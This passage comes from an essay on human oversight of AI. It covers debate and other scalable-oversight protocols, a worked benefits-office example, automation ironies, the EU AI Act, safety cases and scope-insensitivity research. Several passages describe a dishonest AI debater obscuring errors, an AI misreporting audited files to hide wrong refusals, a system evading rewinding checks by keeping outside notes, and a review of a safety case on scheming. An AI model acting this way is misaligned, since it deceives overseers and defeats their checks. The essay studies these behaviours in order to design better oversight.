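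Irving and colleagues show that with optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. Let *H* be the judge's procedure, *q* the question, and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … the statements in order. With a single system, the answer is "yes" if there is some *x*₁ for which *H*(*q*, *x*₁) accepts. In a debate, Alice can win if there is an *x*₁ she can choose such that for every reply *x*₂ from Bob there is an *x*₃ she can choose, and so on, for which *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) accepts. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE question has this form, with a number of turns that is polynomial in the question's length. The second debater matters because Bob tries out the replies that the judge could never go through.

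The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million steps, Alice writes about a million bits (yes-or-no symbols), but the judge needs to read only 23, of which 20 identify the step Bob means and 3 give its two inputs and its result.

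These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge is a procedure that never makes mistakes, and that any evidence the debaters reveal is genuine. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. In their only experiment, which raised a judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Debate in practice also requires debaters of similar ability, with the right incentives, one of whom tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the last requirement particularly worrying because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true in every setting.

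Later work has weakened some of the assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In a debate about a legal contract, the judge would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. The individual judge doesn't have to grasp the whole argument, but the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful human analysis, perhaps very extensive, could have judged correct.

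A harder problem is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent knows there is an error somewhere but cannot find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only assigns a probability to each part of Alice's argument, and Alice has to identify one that is off in a particular direction. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. This protects the judge against obscure arguments, but correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities also fail. The main theorem of an early version contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

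### Splitting questions, criticising answers and ruling out options

Amplification keeps the person in charge but gives them AI assistants. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, discuss choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People's opinions of the designs may be far from ideal, and data on how such systems turn out takes ten years to arrive. So the person asks copies of an AI system narrower questions, such as how useful each design is and what it would cost. These questions can be split further, for instance by asking about construction and maintenance costs separately. The person combines the answers into a verdict, and the developers train the system to give that verdict directly. The improved copies then assist with the next round. At first the assistants are useless and the person can answer only simple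 questions. As the assistants learn to answer those, they help the person answer slightly harder ones.

The method depends on a person working with several copies of the system doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The system learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the tests don't show whether people can split up real questions. Even after a question is split up, someone still has to decide how much reliability is worth in money, or which risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the system will gradually learn these value judgments from the person.

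The simplest kind of help is an AI-written critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person checks whether they are real. With this help, people in Saunders and colleagues' study found about 50% more flaws in summaries, although the models seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having people judge a critique of a critique, on the hypothesis that each level is easier than the one below. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes weak supervisors who comment on a stronger model's work without having to grade it. Useful comments help the model use knowledge it already has, but misleading ones can be worse than no comment.

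With partitioned supervision, nobody judges the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but can say that the illness is not a heart disease. Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, each in a different specialist's field. Each case goes to one specialist at random, who says only whether the illness falls in their field. A "no" rules out one of the four diagnoses.

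This is enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. When the system chooses one of the three wrong diagnoses, a randomly ruled-out wrong option will match its choice a third of the time. If the system picks the ruled-out option in 10% of all cases, its error rate is therefore about 30%. In general, with *K* options and a share *q* of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. However, at this accuracy, the estimate needs nearly four times as many partial verdicts as full diagnoses to be equally precise.

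Yin and colleagues generated the partial verdicts from known answers rather than collecting them from real specialists, who might be unsure or have overlapping fields. The method also needs a fixed list of options. It is easy to rule out a diagnosis, but much harder to say what it would mean to rule out one possible future of a benefits system.

The arguments for all these methods are still mostly about what could work. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

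### A debate about the benefits office

The reviewer in the invented benefits office could ask whether the agent will wrongly refuse more of next year's 2 million claimants than the 6,000 that human caseworkers would. Alice says no and Bob says yes. This is a better question for a debate than whether the agent will wrongly refuse anyone, because any system will.

Suppose the office has run the agent on 100,000 old claims, but nobody knows the right decision for each. A caseworker needs about an hour to settle a claim properly, so settling them all would take one person nearly 60 years. The caseworkers' error rate corresponds to 300 wrong refusals in this pile. The debate could then go as follows:

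1. Alice claims that the agent wrongly refused at most 300 of the 100,000. Bob says it was more.
2. Alice has to divide her 300 between the two halves of the pile. She allows at most 160 in the first half and 140 in the second. If her total is too low, at least one of these numbers must be too low as well, and Bob chooses the half where he thinks it is.
3. Alice divides that half in the same way. After at most 17 rounds a single file is left, and Alice claims that it contains no wrong refusal.
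4. The file belongs to a cleaner whom the agent refused because she earned too much in March. Bob says that the March payment covered three months' work and that the regulations require the office to spread it over all three. Alice accepts the rule but denies that the payment covered three months.
5. The judge opens the payslip, which reads "January to March".

Alice loses. If she had been right about the 300, she could have divided the number truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no error to find. The judge has done 17 small additions and read one payslip, without having to imagine any of the refused claimants, including the cleaner. Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count prime numbers.

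The reviewer may not even need Bob. Chen and colleagues replace the second debater with spot checks, provided that a few wrong answers would not change the conclusion. Suppose the agent made 500 wrong refusals. To make the number look like 300, a dishonest AI system that reports on each file would have to misreport at least 200 files, and a caseworker who rechecks 1,500 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding one of them. Close calls require much more checking. If the true number were 310, the system would need to misreport only 10 files, and the caseworker would have to recheck about 26,000 for the same chance of finding one.

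*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by returning the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot fit its answers to earlier questions. In one test, the checking program looked up about 76 answers where a full recalculation would have needed up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes outside the saved state.

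People also make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for this when a person questions a single language model. In its example, a conference organiser looks for conflicts in a timetable by checking randomly chosen speaker and room requirements. The procedure rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If someone carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives 100 checks is only about 37%.

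The debate so far has been about old claims, but the question was about next year. To answer it, Alice must assert that next year's claimants will resemble the old ones, which the judge cannot check. Bob might reply that a large employer is about to start paying its staff every three months. The judge can check whether the employer has announced this, but not whether it will happen or how many of its workers will claim benefits. Irving and colleagues note that people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, and the same applies to next year's claims until somebody makes them.

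It is even harder to judge what happens to people after a refusal. Alice can describe a claimant who appeals within a week, borrows from her sister and wins. Bob can describe one who misses the deadline and loses her flat. Each step in either story is plausible, but neither story shows what is typical. In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted this problem in simulations with random events, where a dishonest debater can choose a series of individually likely steps that leads to a very unlikely result, but they left it unsolved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later protocols allow for human judgments that vary at random, but the judge still needs some source to consult. At best, the judge can decide which debater's forecast has better support from present facts, and how useful that is depends on how well anyone can forecast such things.

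### Arithmetic in place of feeling

Even if the debates give the reviewer an accurate forecast, the reviewer still has to decide how much it matters. Irving and colleagues admit that it is easy to believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and to doubt it for complex moral questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by the human judgments used in the procedure. If the judge gives 2,000 wrong refusals hardly more weight than 20, even a perfect debate will reach a conclusion that contains the same mistake.

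One answer is that the weighing shouldn't depend on feeling either. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compared empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy favours people who are close to us or resemble us, and it doesn't respond properly to how many people are affected. Bloom wanted people to care about others but to decide by reasoning about harms and benefits. On his view, it matters little that the reviewer cannot feel for 2,000 people, because a decision based on such feelings would probably be worse.

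The usual way to do the arithmetic is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will wrongly refuse 2,000 people, and a 20% chance that the tests missed something and it will wrongly refuse 20,000. The expected number is 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 20,000, or 5,600. This is slightly below the caseworkers' 6,000, so the reviewer should approve the agent if nothing else matters. But 4,000 of the 5,600 come from the less likely case. If the probability of that case rises to 25%, the expected number becomes 6,500 and the reviewer should reject the agent. Probably no one could feel the difference between a 20% and a 25% chance of 20,000 wrongful refusals.

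The sum counts all refusals equally, though some do more harm than others. A family with savings can wait for an appeal, while another might lose its home. Someone has to weight these cases differently, and imagination may well help with that. But the reviewer only has to picture one family at a time, which is within Anders's limit of about ten people. The reviewer could imagine one refusal of each kind as fully as possible, decide how bad it is, and multiply by the number of refusals of that kind.

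Anders would have objected that such harms cannot really be added. Taken literally, this would leave no clear reason to prefer 2,000 wrong refusals to 6,000. He could say that each additional victim matters even though the total means nothing, but the reviewer would still have to choose the smaller number and use arithmetic to find it.

### Anders' likely reply, and binding rules

Anders's better reply would be that knowing the number doesn't restrain anyone, just as knowing the facts about the bomb had not. A reviewer who sees 6,500 in a spreadsheet may still approve the agent if an impatient minister is on the telephone. Scalable oversight might even make approval easier. The judge who read the cleaner's payslip can truthfully say that nobody asked them about anything else. Partitioned supervision deliberately uses the division of labour Anders complained about, and its specialists, who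 each rule out their own field, look a lot like the people he called coagents.

Restraint need not come from the reviewer's feelings. Suppose the office adopts a rule that its staff recheck 1,000 random refusals every month and that the agent stops if more than 20 were wrong. The reviewer cannot waive the rule, and so must switch the agent off even if they feel nothing about the errors. If 1% of refusals are wrong, as in the original example, the chance of a false alarm in any month is less than 1 in 500. If the share rises to 3%, the chance that the rule stops the agent in a given month is about 97%. Zhang and colleagues build a similar rule into their procedure. They fix in advance how much evidence is needed to accept a claim, and the claim fails if the person runs out of time before reaching that amount.

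This answers Anders' objection for the reviewer, but somebody has to write the rule and refuse to repeal it when it becomes inconvenient. Those people need a reason to care, and Anders could say that the problem has only moved to them. It seems easier to handle there, because they decide beforehand, under less pressure, and can think about individual families. The office then needs moral imagination from a few people occasionally, rather than from every reviewer every working day.

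A rule also covers only what the people who wrote it thought to count. People who find the agent so confusing that they never finish an application do not appear among the refusals, so the monthly check would miss them, however many there were. Someone who had tried to imagine using the system might have thought of them. This rule also takes effect only after the agent has harmed people, which is tolerable if the office can correct a wrong refusal and pay what it owes. For a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster, the rule would have to depend on test results from before release, and the people writing it would have to decide which results are bad enough to act on without having seen the harm.

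## The view that oversight fails through job design and organisation

The rule that switches off the benefits agent works only if the staff who recheck 1,000 refusals each month notice the wrong ones. When 3% of refusals are wrong, staff who find every error will almost always stop the agent. If they find only 60% of the errors because they are tired, rushed, or have forgotten how to work out a claim by hand, they will count about 18. That is under the limit of 20, and the same rule will stop the agent in roughly 27% of months.

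People who study work and accidents tend to think that oversight usually fails because of how the job is designed and organised, and that the overseer's imagination matters less. In their view, employers and designers have given the overseer work that hardly anyone could do well, and these same employers and designers could change it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Mostly they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

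Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, an expert may be a beginner again, and has to step in just when something unusual is happening. The expert also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

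Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

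She also described the central problem of scalable oversight decades before it had that name. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, a person can only check whether they seem broadly acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. She thought that if people must check the details, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Debate avoids that inefficiency because its judge examines only one disputed step, but the judge still has to understand that step.

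She also suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until operators can no longer correct it. The machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. She argues that nobody should build a plant if a failure would be too fast for people to handle, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable.

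In the benefits office, the first reviewer may have spent 15 years deciding claims, while their successor has never decided one. Deciding claims without the agent for half a day a week would help, but it would take a tenth of the reviewer's time. A manager might well cut those hours because the agent is rarely wrong. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

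### Why AI agents may wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, with the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent gathers the evidence and writes the plan, its user gets less practice at looking for evidence and doubting conclusions, and gets worse at both. People who use an agent while learning a task may never acquire the skills they need to check it.

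They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert user might have rejected it as badly justified. If the developer takes approvals and rejections at face value, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less careful, though nobody at the company intended it.

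The evidence does not fully support the slogan. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI, for instance to write essays, rather than people who supervise it. Applying those findings to supervision is reasonable for users of coding agents, who largely do both. It is less secure for an inspector who checks an agent's work all day but never relies on the agent for their own. The feedback loop is a plausible mechanism, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

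They propose six groups of remedies:

- Add useful friction. Overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind.
- Save attention for decisions that need it. The agent acts alone within fixed limits, a program checks whatever requires no judgment, and the overseer sees related actions together.
- Monitor the checking, for example by planting known errors or watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
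- Train overseers to recognise likely errors and their own fatigue, and have them regularly do the task without AI.
- Schedule breaks, shifts and changes of task.
- Choose overseers who know the subject and gain nothing from an approval, and don't set them targets that reward speed.

Planted errors would be particularly useful in the benefits office. Suppose a reviewer rereads 2,000 real refusals in a month, and the office mixes in 100 that it knows are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of the planted errors and 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 20 real errors. The office could then correct its monthly count, or lower the count at which the agent stops.

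Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, writing that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them awake. The office could reduce this problem by telling reviewers in advance that it plants errors and identifying each one afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that a measurement may stop measuring what matters once it becomes a target. Reviewers might, for example, become very good at spotting the planted files.

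One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise partway through a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and records will be enough. They reply that the same tired person has to read the explanations, which can also be wrong, and this reply seems stronger than the first. But they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to leave out features that reduce overreliance, even if it knows they help.

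### When a human check makes things worse

Bad oversight may do more harm than no oversight. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

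Green discusses the case of Eric Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial algorithm's risk scores at sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The court allowed this partly because judges would keep their own discretion, but that discretion is a safeguard only if they can tell when a score is wrong. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a more everyday example from Green, the review of decisions to ban Gmail accounts. The reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging them.

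He proposes to replace this with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The benefits office would have to measure how many wrong refusals its reviewers catch before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

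The harm a human check does depends on what would have happened without it. If the office would have rejected an unsupervised agent, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because the reviewer's presence got the agent approved. But if the office would have used the agent anyway, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in the files they read is an improvement. Green's argument is therefore strongest for controversial systems, which people accept because they are promised a human check.

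### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU's main rule on human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

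Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But an overseer who knows about the bias may still have 400 files to approve in a day, too many to check carefully. The provider can supply a clear screen, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many files each person gets. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

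Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, and each may take less care because the other is also checking.

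None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the rules start on August 2, 2028. The stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An office that introduced its agent in 2026 could therefore run it for about four years before Article 14 applied.

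The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient "AI literacy" among the people who work with their systems, and now they only have to take measures to support it. If oversight fails mainly because of how organisations prepare and organise people, this change makes failure more likely, though its stated purpose is to relieve a burden that fell particularly on smaller companies.

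### Must one person understand the whole?

Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system and its output. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked for more in their 2018 account of "meaningful human control", which they developed mainly for autonomous weapons. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, how it might affect the world, and that other people may legitimately hold those effects against that person.

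The term comes from discussions of moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Likewise, an overseer who has only seconds to react may have had months beforehand to learn what the system does. Control in this sense doesn't require a person to approve every action.

The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone involved may mean well. In the benefits office, the supplier's engineers might know that the agent misreads payments covering several months, while the director who signs the approval and will have to answer for it has never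 heard of the problem.

This is close to Anders' chain of partial actions, none of which required a conscience. Tracing rules out such a chain by requiring someone who knows enough and knows that they are answerable. That person doesn't have to picture or mourn the victims. The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A director who had the engineers' report in a drawer was in a position to understand it. That may be enough to blame the director, but it didn't help the people whose claims the agent refused.

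### What an organisation can know

Engineers who work on dangerous systems often divide understanding among many people and rely on procedures to bring it together. Suppose 40 local offices each overturn one refusal because the agent misread a payment that covered three months. To each office, the error looks like a one-off. If they all report the cause to a central register, the organisation has evidence of a systematic fault before anyone suspects one. Someone reading the register can then find the fault without having met any of the claimants.

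According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), safety engineers generally believe that organisations can often anticipate and avoid catastrophic accidents if they pay enough attention to their processes and learn from near misses. The paper recommends that auditors of AI companies ask both whether a safety policy exists and whether staff actively look for hidden weaknesses. Organisations also depend on staff being willing to report problems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) warns that people who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decisions cannot oversee it properly. A caseworker will probably stop reporting overturned refusals if their manager treats each one as a delay.

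Staged release gives an organisation time to learn. The office could start with 20,000 claims and have caseworkers check all 2,000 refusals before any letter goes out. They could catch about 20 wrong refusals before anyone was harmed. The office would learn about the agent's errors but not about what wrongly refused people do next, since nobody would have been wrongly refused. A later stage has to let some decisions take effect, and it has to last long enough for the results to appear. If it usually takes six months for unpaid rent to end in eviction, a three-month trial will be too short to show it.

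Safety cases are meant to bring such evidence together before a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that using a system in a particular setting does not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and the result goes to the people who decide, such as a board or a regulator. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good practice isn't enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life.

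Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a language model available to anyone with a free account. It has four parts:

1. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance.
2. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million.
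3. The argument breaks this down into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks particular dangerous abilities.
4. The evidence for these claims includes test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

No one could confirm by observation that a system meets the objective. Even 10,000 years of accident-free operation, added up over many copies of the system, would rule out only yearly accident probabilities above about 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the objective. People would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the argument that the system is safe. Different specialists can vouch for different claims in that argument, but somebody has to consider them together. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

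Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Green makes a similar complaint about human oversight, and a long safety case might reassure a board even more than a human reviewer who can stop the system.

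*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates some of the practical difficulties. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims while evading control. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the natural bias of people who write such arguments. They found that the main claim was underspecified and that the case did not adequately describe the setting in which people would use and oversee the model. It also lacked assurance about the organisation and its processes. The tests measured behaviour on specific tasks, but the claim was that the model lacked an internal ability. The reviewers concluded that nobody could assess the remaining risk from the document. They applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, which is stricter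 than a research exercise needs.

Anders would probably see this as a longer chain of coagents. Each specialist vouches for one claim, the reviewer vouches for the document, the board relies on the reviewer, and everybody has a good conscience. He thought that dividing the work destroyed insight into the whole. But nobody in the chain that produced the hydrogen bomb had the job of saying what all the partial actions amounted to, and a safety case creates that job. The DeepMind review suggests that this is also the hardest part to do well, since several of the gaps concerned the overall claim and the wider setting. It also suggests that outsiders who look for such gaps can find them. A register or a safety case cannot make an organisation willing to delay a release because of them.

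### Where the three views disagree

Anders, scalable oversight researchers and those who blame job design and organisation could each be right about some overseers. They disagree mainly on five questions.

1. Do people's judgments follow the size of a harm? Anders says that they don't, and that people feel less restraint as the harm grows. For the other two views this matters less, as long as calculations or fixed rules do the weighing.
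2. Does checking last? Bainbridge and Mitchell and colleagues expect it to fade in badly designed jobs and to improve when the job changes. If it fades however good the job is, their remedies are in trouble.
3. Can assistance make up for a weak judge? Scalable oversight depends on this. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is a reason for doubt, at least where the judge cannot follow even the narrow point in dispute.
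4. Can anyone foresee the effects of a system before approving it? If not, a well-rested overseer with a vivid imagination and an honest AI assistant would still be guessing, and much would depend on releasing systems slowly and being able to withdraw them.
5. Can institutions learn in time? Incident reports and staged release need early failures that are small enough to survive and clear enough to recognise. Wiener's worry that understanding arrives too late applies to organisations as well, particularly when they cannot take back what they have released.

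## Do judgments grow with the size of the harm?

Anders thought that people can imagine perhaps ten victims, and that their restraint weakens as a deed grows beyond what they can imagine. Researchers can test part of this by asking different people about harms of different sizes and comparing their answers. If the answers hardly differ even when one harm is much larger than another, the judgments show scope insensitivity.

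The idea comes from research on the senses. People notice a change relative to what is already there, so adding a candle visibly brightens a room lit by one candle but not a room lit by a hundred. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a power law for this: the felt size of something is proportional to its real size raised to an exponent, typically below 1. If the exponent for brightness is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

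*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites experiments that found an exponent of 0.32 for deaths in wars, so a war that killed ten times as many people would seem about twice as large. But when participants saw the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, which means their judgments were almost proportional. This is a problem for Anders's view, because if the limit belonged to the human imagination itself, it should not disappear when the losses are given per day.

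### Paying to save birds

To put a price on damage to nature, economists often ask people how much they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups of nearly 300 people each about preventing the accidental deaths of migratory waterfowl. One group read about 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and the last about 200,000. On average, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in every group, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

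Taken at face value, the answers imply that a hundredfold increase in dead birds raised the value by a tenth, an exponent of about 0.02. The answers varied a lot within each group, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Given that spread, the true difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds could be as much as about $37, which would still be an increase of less than half.

People could give flat answers in a survey like this even if they grasped the numbers. For the answers to be proportional, people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have had to offer $8,000 for 200,000, which is more than most people could afford. Someone might also care about whether a species survives rather than how many birds die, and losing 200,000 may threaten a common species no more than losing 2,000.

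Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that better surveys can generally avoid the problem. Respondents may take a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, think in different units from the researcher, or doubt that anyone will deliver the promised good. They may also see a connection that the researcher missed. If a survey describes a plan to buy a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species living there, respondents may reasonably assume that all five will benefit and offer as much as they would to protect all five.

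Carson found more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people. By a later tally of his review, only four of 22 studies found no response to scope, and two more had mixed results. He also re-examined a famous example. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay 50% more to protect the fish in all the lakes.

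Carson notes that Exxon sponsored a collection of research critical of contingent valuation, and that Desvousges and Kahneman were among those who testified to a government panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Companies that may have to pay for oil spills have a financial interest in discrediting the method, but that doesn't make the bird data wrong.

Most of these tests check only whether people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, object that a response can be statistically significant and still too small. They found only three studies that made it possible to judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, reply that this criticism misinterprets their own survey. According to the OECD,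 the economist Jerry Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012 and defended using experts to set such values.

For oversight, how much a reviewer's judgment changes with the size of the harm matters more than whether it changes at all. A reviewer who considers 2,000 wrong refusals 10% worse than 20 is sensitive to scope by the usual test, but this helps the claimants very little. Carson's evidence is therefore good evidence against the claim that people ignore numbers altogether, but weaker evidence against the claim that they give large numbers too little weight.

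### Lives saved and lives at risk

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues avoided the problem of household budgets by asking students to judge programmes that somebody else would pay for. In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees, where it would keep about 1,500 people alive whatever the camp's size. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at an average of 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59%. These figures exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

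In an earlier experiment with 54 students, 44% said it was better to save 4,500 lives in the smaller camp. Hardly anyone gave practical reasons for this, such as that people in a large camp might riot over scarce water or that the disease might return faster there. One student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, but several of those seven used it as an argument for the larger camp.

Another 165 students imagined running a charity and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Most (65%) wanted a treatment to save more lives if the disease was more common. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28% who gave the same number for every disease had a median of only 100, so they also seem to have valued each life far more highly.

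The same students then saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. Now most of them favoured the one that saved the most people, and only about 16% ranked the treatments by the share of victims they saved.

The students in these experiments seem to have compared the lives saved with the size of the problem. This is slightly different from what Anders described. Nobody can picture 1,500 people in either camp, so the limits of imagination do not explain why the same 1,500 count for less in the larger one. In the benefits office, a correction that prevents 100 wrong refusals would look more worthwhile if the agent made 200 than if it made 2,000. Likewise, staff at a company with a billion users might dismiss a harm to 1,000 people that would horrify staff at a company with 5,000.

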